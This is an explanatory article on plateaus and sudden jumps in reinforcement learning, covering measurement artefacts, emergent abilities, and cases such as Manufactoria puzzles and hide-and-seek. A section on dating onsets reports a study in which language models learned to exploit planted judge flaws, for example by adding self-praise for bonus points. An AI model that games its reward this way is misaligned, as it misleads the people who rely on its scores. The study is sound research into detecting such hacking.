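# Sudden performance jumps after plateaus in reinforcement learning

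## Learning curves, plateaus and jumps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what it did, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Engineers train game-playing programs and robots this way, and now also use it to improve large language models at mathematics and programming. Performance often improves unevenly during training. It can stay almost unchanged for hundreds or thousands of training steps and then improve within a small fraction of that time. Researchers have called these episodes plateaus, phase transitions, grokking and "aha moments", though these terms do not all mean the same thing.

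### A mouse, a grid and some cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a task small enough to illustrate every basic term. The agent is a mouse in a 13 × 13 grid. The outer ring is wall, the inner 11 × 11 cells are open, and one of the open cells holds a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right (a move into the wall leaves it where it is). The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out.

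The *agent* is the program that moves the mouse. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 states. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a neural network here, so changing the policy means changing the network's numerical parameters.

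The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Elliott and colleagues multiply the reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so a mouse that arrives at step T gets a return of γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.98, the return is about 0.92 for arriving in five steps, about 0.68 for arriving in twenty, and 0 for never arriving. An agent that maximises return therefore takes short paths.

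*Regret* is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own expected return, so a perfect mouse has zero regret. This definition, used in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies to a single policy; theorists often study the total regret accumulated over training instead. Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly because their task had so few states. In larger tasks, researchers usually have to estimate performance from a sample of episodes, which makes their curves noisier.

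A *learning curve* plots return or regret against the amount of training. In one of the mouse runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner far more often than anywhere else, and regret fell in steps. With an untrained network, the mouse moved at random. Very early in training, it began to go up or left with equal probability, whatever the state, and regret then stayed roughly level for a long time. Regret then fell quickly, and the mouse now took a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. After another long plateau, regret fell quickly again, and the mouse then went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

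### How reward changes the policy

The simplest way to train a policy of this kind is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The agent plays some episodes under its current policy, and the algorithm then shifts the parameters so that the actions it took become more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, a for the action, s for the state and R for the return:

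Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that action fastest. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, summarizes the effect as making actions that lead to high returns more likely and actions that lead to low returns less likely. For the mouse, bad moves become less likely only indirectly. An episode that times out has a return of 0, so it leaves the policy unchanged. Bad moves become rarer because good moves become more common and the four probabilities must add up to one.

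REINFORCE is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns from data generated by the current policy. This creates a problem that recurs in the study of plateaus. As Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) write in *Ray Interference*, "an incompetent agent will not generate much relevant training data". They analyze a one-step task in which each situation has exactly one right action. Averaged over the policy's choices, the update toward the right action is weighted by the probability that the policy already gives it. If the policy picks that action once in a thousand tries, the other 999 teach it nothing. A supervised learner avoids this problem because the trainer shows it the right answer every time. Schaul and colleagues call the dependence of learning speed on current performance *coupling*.

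*Off-policy* methods learn from data that another policy produced. That policy is often an earlier version of the same network, whose episodes are kept in a replay buffer, but it can also be one that acts at random. A rare success in the buffer can be reused in many updates, which loosens the coupling between the current policy and the data it learns from. But old data reflect the behaviour of an earlier policy. One standard correction multiplies each stored episode's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it.

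The same scheme applies to language models. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), an episode is a whole answer, and in the simplest case an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that paper. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. The group mean replaces the second large network that PPO, an older algorithm, trains to predict reward.

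Take a group of eight answers of which one is right. The mean reward is 0.125, the right answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the single success gets a strong push. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of N attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and so has any effect:

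1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the *success probability*, the chance that one attempt by the current policy earns the reward. With eight attempts per group, about 99% of groups are useful when p = 0.5, fewer than 1% when p = 0.001, and none when p = 0. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an example of the last case, a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt in every group failed.

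### What counts as a plateau

Nearly everyone recognises a plateau on sight, but an exact definition helps, because flat parts of a learning curve come in kinds that call for different explanations. Schaul and colleagues supply one. Let J be the expected return, and let J′, J″ and J‴ be its first, second and third derivatives with respect to training time. The curve has an *ε-plateau* at a point where

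0 ≤ J′ ≤ ε,  J″ = 0,  J‴ > 0.

The condition on J′ means that performance is not falling and is improving no faster than some small rate ε. The conditions on J″ and J‴ together mean that learning slows down until this point and speeds up after it. Under suitable smoothness conditions, such a plateau delays learning by on the order of 1/ε steps, so a plateau that is ten times flatter delays it roughly ten times as long. The right value of ε varies by task because it depends on the scale of the reward and on what counts as a unit of training.

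A single S-shaped curve, which starts flat, climbs and levels off, has no plateau under this definition, despite its two flat ends, because a plateau requires the curve to speed up again after slowing down. The curve's second derivative is zero only in the middle of the climb, where it changes from speeding up to slowing down, the opposite of the change required. Two S-curves placed one after the other, far enough apart, produce a plateau where they join.

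The flat beginning of the S is an *initial flat stretch*, in which performance barely improves from the start of training. The flat end is final convergence, in which improvement keeps slowing and no further rise follows. Schaul and colleagues excluded both when they measured how flat the plateaus in their experiments were. The difference between an initial flat stretch and a plateau matters for explaining why an agent isn't improving. An agent on a plateau has already learned something, and what it learned may be part of the reason it is stuck. For an agent on an initial flat stretch, the most likely causes are a missing reward signal or a skill that has to form before any reward can arrive.

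Real learning curves are noisy, and a third derivative computed from noisy data is nearly worthless, so in experiments people smooth the curve, set a threshold or simply look at it. A second practical problem is that the three kinds of flatness differ in what comes before and after, and someone watching a run has seen only what came before. *What Broke & Why* calls a flat reward at the start normal and not yet a failure, which is sound advice, but its own 156-step run never earned a point. The mouse agent presents the same difficulty later in training. Had Elliott and colleagues stopped the run at checkpoint 2,000, they would have had an agent that had settled into heading for the corner and often missed the cheese. They could have learned from the exact regret that a better policy existed, but not whether more training would find it.

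Much of the literature uses "plateau" for any flat period before a rise. For example, in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They describe a long plateau of near-zero reward before the pass rate rose sharply, but by the definition above this is an initial flat stretch. The middle levels of the mouse's staircase do meet the definition of a plateau.

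### Jump, phase transition, grokking

A *jump* is a rise in performance that is brief compared with the flat period before it. The term describes only the shape of the curve, not its cause.

A *phase transition*, as people who study agents mostly use the term, is a change from one qualitatively distinct policy to another. For the mouse, going from "up or left at random" to "shortest path to the corner" is such a change. Elliott and colleagues detected these changes from the policy itself. They treated each policy as a point in a space with four coordinates per state, one for each move's probability, and counted the agent as being in a phase when its distance from that phase's ideal behaviour was below 15% of the largest possible distance. They could therefore date a change of policy without looking at the regret curve. (They also write of Bayesian phase transitions, a related idea about where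 probability concentrates among possible parameter settings.)

In the mouse runs, the jumps and the changes of policy mostly coincide, which makes the two terms easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. Most pairs of cells have several shortest paths between them, so a mouse could change its policy from going up first to going left first without affecting its return. A curve can also climb steeply because an agent does the same thing more reliably. The network can also change while both policy and return stay nearly the same. In the last phase of every run, Elliott and colleagues saw their measure of the network's complexity fall gradually while the policy and its regret barely changed.

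*Grokking* is the hardest of these terms to define. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced it in *Grokking* (2022) for supervised learning, where a network trains on a fixed set of examples with known answers. In their best-known case, a small network saw half of the table for division modulo 97 and had to fill in the other half. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of success until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy. This was surprising because of the long delay between fitting the training examples and handling unseen ones. The delay was shorter with larger training sets. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers consider a case more typical of grokking the longer this delay is, the closer training performance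 is to perfect, and the more abrupt the late rise in test performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats cases where test and training performance improve together as a different phenomenon.

Recent reinforcement learning papers use "grokking" to describe a sudden jump in training performance. Sun and colleagues report it in the bouncing-ball task, where the pass rate on the training problems stays near zero and then jumps to about 0.7 around step 200. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes grokking-type transitions, in which the training reward stalls and then climbs, and compares them to grokking in supervised learning. The curves look similar, but in Power and colleagues' supervised experiment the network has already mastered its training data during the plateau, and only the test curve is flat.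 In the reinforcement learning cases, the agent has not yet learned anything that raises the training reward. An account of how a memorised solution gives way to a general one therefore can't explain these jumps by itself, because the agent has no memorised solution that earns full reward during the plateau.

Supervised learning does have a closer parallel. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence modulo 17. Every step used a fresh batch of examples, so training and test error were nearly equal. The error stayed high for a long time and then dropped abruptly, a pattern they call abrupt learning. Between steps 50 and 150 the error barely fell, but the network's attention to the relevant inputs steadily increased. When they artificially strengthened this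 attention, the drop came sooner, and when they weakened it, the drop came later. Change that brings an improvement closer before performance shows it is called *hidden progress*.

That flat curve looks much like the one in *What Broke & Why*, although one network was well on its way to a solution and the other was receiving no learning signal. The curve alone therefore cannot explain a jump in reinforcement learning. An explanation also has to identify what was changing, or what was missing, while the curve was flat.

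## Telling a jump in the agent from a jump in the measurement

Before looking for the cause of a jump, a researcher has to check that the agent changed abruptly. The shape of a learning curve also depends on the scoring rule, the runs and tasks included in each point, and the conditions under which the agent played. A strict scoring rule or a change of conditions during training can make steady improvement look like a jump. Averaging across runs or tasks usually makes jumps look like steady improvement.

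### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a 20-step task gives 1 point if every step is right and 0 otherwise. If the agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the other steps, it succeeds with probability q²⁰.

| Accuracy per step (q) | Chance of success (q²⁰) | log₁₀ of that chance | Average number of steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0008 | −3.10 | 14.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | −0.92 | 18.0 |
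| 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.45 | 19.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.09 | 19.8 |

The last column assumes that the agent plays on after a mistake. If q rises at a constant rate from 0.50 to 1 over 1,000 updates, the agent succeeds only about 1% of the time after 600 updates, 12% after 800 and 82% after 980. A plot of the success rate shows a long flat stretch and then a jump, although q grows by the same amount at every update. A plot of the average number of right steps would be a straight line.

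A small test makes the flat part look even flatter. At q = 0.70, the chance of success is more than 800 times what it was at q = 0.50, but a test of 100 episodes still has a 92% chance of containing no successes and therefore scoring exactly zero. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 3,750 episodes.

Real steps are rarely independent. Mistakes cluster in hard episodes, and agents recover from some of them, so the success rate at low accuracy is often higher than q²⁰. The curve keeps its general shape as long as success requires many things to go right together.

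In reinforcement learning, the score is often also the reward, which adds a complication. At q = 0.70, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 0.6% of the time. Under GRPO, the scoring rule that makes the curve look flat then also leaves the agent with almost nothing to learn from, so the steady rise in q would have to come from somewhere else, such as easier tasks in the same training run. The measurement effect is easier to study in ordinary language-model training, where the test score doesn't affect the updates, and researchers have argued about it there for several years.

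### The dispute over emergent abilities

That argument was mostly about model size and only secondarily about training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these abilities looked emergent because of how researchers scored them. The reasoning is the same as for the 20-step task. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability of about p^L, so a smooth rise in p produces a sharp rise in accuracy on long answers. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, changes roughly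 in proportion to the error per token and shows no such jump.

They tested this on the GPT-3 family of models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the answers fixed and changed only the score, the jump turned into a gradual climb. When they added more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier annotator had listed appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. They also produced a jump in small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. Squared error improved smoothly with network size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the score counted only reconstructions within a fixed error.

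Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some published emergent abilities were artefacts, not that real ones are impossible. Some of their evidence is open to objection. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that if the right sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one token, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the logarithmic accuracy axis in the test with more problems, because a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% can look smooth on it. The same objection applies to any logarithmic plot of success, including those that reveal early progress in reinforcement learning.

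An abrupt change is more telling when it shows up in a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both scores began to improve once the model's general training loss fell below a certain value, just as accuracy did. This shows that the turning point is real, though a plot against loss cannot show how quickly the improvement came in training time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary.

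The latest survey of the question is by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They conclude that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a change in the model's mechanisms. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis in which Sun and Wang examined two sets of published models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But a trend fitted across thousands of different models is a kind of average, so it can hide jumps.

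### Averages over runs

Researchers usually repeat a training run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial parameters and the chance events of training, and then plot the mean score. Suppose the score in each of ten runs goes from 0 to 1 in a single update, the first at update 100, the second at update 200 and so on. The mean rises by 0.1 every 100 updates and reaches 1 at update 1,000. With more runs, the small steps merge into a ramp. The mean at any time is the fraction of these runs that have jumped by then, so its slope reflects how widely the jumps are spread over training and can't be used to tell how fast any single run improved.

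Averaging learning curves can hide sudden jumps, a problem psychologists recognized long before machine learning researchers did. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from about 50% correct to nearly 100%, but at different times, so the average curve climbed gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace warnings about averaged animal data back to the 1930s. In the best-known analysis, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) compared averaged and individual learning curves from several standard animal experiments. The averages rose gradually, while individual animals often went abruptly from the untrained level of responding to the trained one. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that averaging had produced the familiar smooth curve.

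Individual learning curves aren't always steps, however. Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to expect food, and found that responding often started late but then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning strengthens smoothly from the first trial, but produces a response only above a threshold, fitted each rat's data equally well. So even while a single animal's responses stay flat, its learning can be changing steadily, for much the same reason as in the 20-step task.

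Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar averaging effect in neural networks. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the mean score rose fairly gradually, while the most common result jumped. Someone who trained one network per size could see a jump or a smooth trend depending on the seed. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing exact-match score with a continuous error score, so the choice of score had not created them.

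The simplest remedy is to plot each run as its own line. If there are too many lines to read, a researcher can align the runs at the point where each first reaches some criterion, then average them. When Smith and Ell did this with their simulated learners, the jump reappeared in full.

Aligning runs this way can also add a jump, because every run is below the criterion just before the alignment point and above it just after, so noise alone will produce a step. Smith and Ell checked how large this effect was in experiments where people learned to sort images into two categories. The participants' accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 at the alignment point, and simulations showed that almost all of the rise was genuine. A smaller rise in a noisier curve would deserve more suspicion. Reinforcement learning researchers can easily avoid the problem by finding the alignment point with one set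 of test episodes and measuring performance with another.

Smoothing a single run also makes a jump look gradual. If each point is the mean return of the last 100 episodes, an instantaneous jump becomes a ramp 100 episodes long. Moore and Kuchibhotla make the same complaint about animal studies that report one average per training session, because an animal can improve sharply within a session.

### Changes in how the agent plays and what it plays

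Moore and Kuchibhotla also describe an experiment in which mice learned to lick after one tone and hold back after another. In occasional trials with no reward available, the mice told the tones apart much earlier in training than they did in ordinary trials, so they had learned the difference before it showed in their ordinary performance.

Exploration can have a comparable effect. Many algorithms make the agent act at random some fraction of the time so that it tries actions its policy would otherwise avoid. Suppose an agent has learned the 20-step task perfectly but still picks randomly among four actions on 10% of steps. A random action is right a quarter of the time, so accuracy per step is 0.925 and the agent succeeds in 21% of episodes. If the schedule cuts random actions to 1% of steps, success rises to 86% at once, although the network has learned nothing new. In language models,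 changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, can have the same effect.

A change in the reward can be equally misleading. If a programmer adds points for reaching a halfway mark, the return of every agent that already reaches it goes up immediately. A change in the mix of tasks can also shift the score. An agent that solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones scores 26% when four in five problems are hard, and 74% when four in five are easy. Curricula, which move from easier to harder tasks during training, often produce drops for this reason. The mean reward can also jump when the training program starts discarding problems on which every attempt failed, because the mean then covers only the remaining problems.

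Such changes can also cause real learning, because they alter the data the agent trains on. To separate the two effects, a researcher can test the checkpoint saved just before the change under both the old and new settings. The difference between the two scores is due to measurement alone. Running the same test on later checkpoints, under the same settings, shows any further improvement.

### Better measurements

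The best protection is therefore a fixed test, separate from the training return, with the same tasks, scoring and amount of randomness throughout. The success rate on that test should be plotted on a logarithmic axis as well as an ordinary one. In the 20-step example, the rise from one in a million to one in 1,250 is invisible on an ordinary axis but covers almost half the distance from the starting point to certain success on a logarithmic one.

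A logarithmic plot needs some successes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the agent has had none, the researcher can run more test episodes. A researcher who already knows a correct solution can instead add up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to that solution's steps, which works even when the agent has never produced it. This method underestimates the chance of success if the task has other solutions.

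For language models, a common tool is *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem succeeds. With success probability p and independent attempts it equals

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At q = 0.70 in the 20-step task, a single attempt succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, but pass@1000 is already about 55%. A large K can therefore reveal progress during what looks like a flat stretch. However, pass@1000 also rises steeply, from about 10% to nearly 100% as p goes from 0.0001 to 0.01. A large K moves the apparent jump earlier instead of removing it, which is a good reason to plot several values of K. On questions with few possible answers, a thousand attempts will also include lucky guesses.

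Partial credit works if the partial score tracks real progress. The number of correct steps does this in the 20-step task, but the number of matching tokens may not, as the example of 9724 and 2724 shows. A partial score can be useful for testing even when it would make a poor reward, because an agent trained on it may learn to collect partial points without finishing the task.

Averaging over skills can hide jumps, just as averaging over runs can. If an agent learns ten skills abruptly at ten different times, its overall score rises in small steps that look like a ramp. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each capability separately at every checkpoint. In one of their examples, researchers measured how well a language model uses earlier text by subtracting its prediction error at the 50th token from its error at the 500th, which removes most of what the two errors have in common.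 The difference changed abruptly during training, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

Separate scores can also show that a jump is less interesting than it looks. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture that included some multiple-choice exam questions. At one mixture, some copies scored near 0% on the exam and others scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from random guessing. The copies near 0% had failed to answer in the required format. Most of the gap between 0% and 25% therefore came from format, which a single accuracy curve would not have separated from knowledge of the subjects. The same confusion can arise in reinforcement learning on language models whenever an automatic checker gives no points to a correct answer that it cannot parse.

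### Dating the onset

Even with a good score, the measured onset of a jump depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In the example where q rises steadily, success passes 1% at about update 590 and 50% at about update 930, and either could reasonably be called the onset. If performance is rising at rate r, raising the threshold by d delays the onset by roughly d/r, so the choice of threshold matters much more for a gradual jump than for an abrupt one.

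An agent can also raise its return by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured this. The researchers trained a small language model with GRPO and used a larger model to judge its answers. They planted a known flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. Hacking appeared in six of their eight combinations of task and flaw.

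To date the onset, they tracked the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature, both smoothed over five steps. They defined the onset as the first step at which both measures had passed their thresholds. They tried every combination of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave twelve candidate onsets per run.

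| Training task | Feature that earned the bonus | Earliest and latest onset (step) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91–95 | 4 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460–466 | 6 |
| Medical questions | Polite or reassuring closing | 68–79 | 11 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478–492 | 14 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 115–161 | 46 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301–443 | 142 |

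The intervals are narrow in runs where the behaviour took over quickly. In the run with the widest interval, the three-part format spread gradually. In the run with a width of 46, some answers already contained the favoured words before the model began to exploit them. Wang and colleagues used the most frequent candidate as the reference onset, which for the three-part format was step 301, the start of the interval. An automated detector put that onset at step 383, which is 82 steps late by the single date but well within the interval. If a paper reports only one onset step, readers cannot tell these situations apart.

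A change-point test doesn't require the researcher to choose a performance threshold. The simplest version fits one constant level to the whole curve, then fits two levels separated by a single break, trying the break at every possible time, and checks whether the best break improves the fit by more than noise would. A steady ramp also passes this test, because two levels fit a ramp better than one, so it is worth also fitting a ramp or an S-curve of adjustable width and reporting the width. Neighbouring checkpoints are only a few updates apart, so their errors are correlated, and a test that treats those errors as independent will find too many breaks.

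Other methods identify different events. Software from a statistics group at MIT marks learning at the first trial from which one can be 95% certain that the subject will stay above chance for the rest of the experiment. That trial may come well before any jump. Barez and colleagues describe models that use several training measures together to divide a run into phases, which can detect a change that no single measure shows clearly.

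The choice of time axis can also make a gradual rise look like a jump. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, the late rise in test accuracy looks sudden when plotted against the logarithm of the step count, as grokking curves usually are. On a linear axis, the rise lasts several times longer than the flat stretch before it, so it does not count as a jump.

### Changes inside the network

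Even when a jump in performance is well dated, the change inside the network may have happened at a different time, and one can be gradual while the other is abrupt. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. Many heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in performance. In another model, attention patterns that followed sentence structure formed before the model's score on a grammar test improved. Internal change can also come later, as in the mouse agent, whose network kept getting simpler after its policy had settled.

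Researchers need measurements other than the return to catch such changes. They can test whether the actions respond to a particular observation, whether training on one skill damages another, or how the local learning coefficient (a measure of the network's complexity) changes. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the published examples are retrospective. The researchers knew when the jump had happened and searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it, which is much easier than predicting a jump during a run.

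Sceptics doubt that long flat periods are typical of learning. In their view, a network on a flat stretch is usually improving slowly rather than stuck behind a barrier. The long delay in the famous cases of grokking appears only with an intermediate number of examples, because a network learns the general rule directly when it has plenty and only memorises when it has too few. Barez and colleagues agree that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks.

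The sceptics are partly right about reinforcement learning, because how often plateaus and jumps appear in published work depends partly on which tasks researchers chose and how capable the agent was when training began. An all-or-nothing reward and a task that the starting policy almost never solves are enough to produce a flat start. But if the starting policy already solves half the problems, nearly every group of attempts provides a learning signal, and there is no obvious reason for a delay.

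## Documented jumps, and runs that improve smoothly

The best-documented jumps in language-model training come from problems that the starting model almost never solves. Published runs that improve smoothly mostly use broad collections of problems, and the starting model can often solve many of them already. Older cases from games show abrupt changes of strategy, but it is less clear that performance jumped at the same time.

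### A puzzle the model never solved

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming problems, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to do something it could not do before. Sceptics hold that it only makes a model more reliable at tasks it already solves occasionally. Part of DELTA adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a string of coloured letters. A *puller* removes the first letter and routes the robot according to its colour, and a *painter* adds a letter to the end. The researchers replaced the game's drawings with a small programming language of their own, so no model could have seen solutions in that form.

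The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Each puzzle requires a program that accepts a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red), and rejects it otherwise. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that covered all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times in a row, and its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

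Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 48 puzzles per step, with 16 attempts at each. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, the model made no progress. When they instead rewarded the fraction of tests passed, that fraction rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and the share of fully correct programs stayed negligible. Finally, they trained with partial credit first and then switched to the full-pass reward. Success stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

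Two published answers to the BRRR puzzle show what changed during training. Before training, the model correctly planned to track how much of BRRR it had matched. But its program rejected the robot at the first letter that did not match, so it could accept only tapes that began with BRRR. The model missed this error and listed BBRRR as a tape the program would accept, although the program would reject it at the second B. After training, the program returned to the appropriate earlier stage after a mismatch and kept reading. It also handled yellow and green letters. This is only one puzzle, but it suggests that the model already knew the general method and had to learn how to recover from a mismatch.

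### How much the all-or-nothing score explains

A full-pass score can hide steady progress, as in the 20-step task. In the run that used only partial credit, it hid little, because the partial score had also stopped rising. It is harder to tell whether there was progress in the 450 steps after the switch. A full-pass rate "below 1%" could have risen almost a hundredfold from 0.01%, and the rise would be invisible on an ordinary plot. The programs may also have been passing more tests without passing all of them. Plotting the full-pass rate on a logarithmic scale, alongside the partial score, would show whether there was gradual progress of either kind.

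The full-pass score was also the reward, which probably matters more. With a success probability of 0.1%, on average fewer than one of the 48 groups in each step contains a success, and nearly half of all steps contain none. At 1%, about seven groups do, and at 50% nearly all of them do. More groups contain successes as the model improves, which steepens the curve. The same method also solves all the HAS puzzles, so an update that helps with one puzzle can help with the other 741. If the puzzles were unrelated, the model would be more likely to learn a few at a time.

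But the scoring rule alone does not determine the curve's shape. In another family, REGEX, the starting model occasionally succeeded. Sun and colleagues rewarded one copy only for full passes from the start and gave another a 100-step warm-up on partial credit. Measured by the same all-or-nothing score, the copy with the warm-up improved faster and more steadily, while the other improved slowly, with occasional setbacks.

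Performance also stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose suddenly when the researchers trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, on HAS, and when they trained Qwen3-4B on REGEX. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued past the jump. The published settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the 450-step delay would vary between runs.

### Attempts to bring the jump forward

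If the delay comes from a shortage of successes, reusing the few that occur should shorten it. Sun and colleagues saved successful answers and, when the same puzzle came up again, added up to three recent ones to the group. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. They suspect the slower finish was because the saved answers came from older versions of the policy.

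They also tried telling the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue its answer. Combining this with replay also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution after reading the feedback.

An easier set of puzzles can replace the warm-up, but difficulty alone did not predict which set would work. Two copies of the model first trained on the same basic puzzles. One then trained on REGEX, where the program must recognise tapes that fit a pattern, such as one or more repetitions of BRB followed by any number of RRs. The other trained on COMPR, where the program must read the tape as a binary number and accept it if the number is, say, at least 27. The two families are about equally hard for language models. When both copies moved on to HAS, the one trained on REGEX mastered it almost completely, while the one trained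 on COMPR stayed at a low pass rate. REGEX and HAS both require matching a sequence of letters, and COMPR does not.

In one family, PREPEND, the full-pass rate stayed at zero throughout, even with partial credit. PREPEND requires a program that puts letters at the front of the tape, although painters can only add them at the end. The partial score rose slightly and then levelled off. During the flat stretch, an observer could not have told from the full-pass rate whether a run would end like HAS or like PREPEND.

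### A second jump, in simulated physics

The bouncing-ball run, in which the pass rate jumped to about 0.7 near step 200, needed no warm-up. The starting model could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so Sun and colleagues used the full-pass reward from the start. The training set had 6,000 problems in six families, with features such as rotating balls, moving containers, gravity or several balls. For each problem, the model had to write a program that predicted the balls' positions at a given time.

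After the jump, the model wrote programs that handled collisions properly, and much of this ability carried over to problems outside the training set. It solved 70–85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up and only a few percent three levels up. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had only met separately, such as a moving container with gravity. Before training, it had solved almost none of these. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with unusual starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

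### Strategies in hide-and-seek

Similar jumps appeared earlier in game-playing agents. In the best-known case, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each moment, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

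Over hundreds of millions of episodes, the teams went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Approximate start (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building shelters from boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get over the walls | Seekers | 100 million |
| Moving the ramps far away and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
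| Standing on a box and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, but the seekers then learned to push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding, which the simulation allowed.

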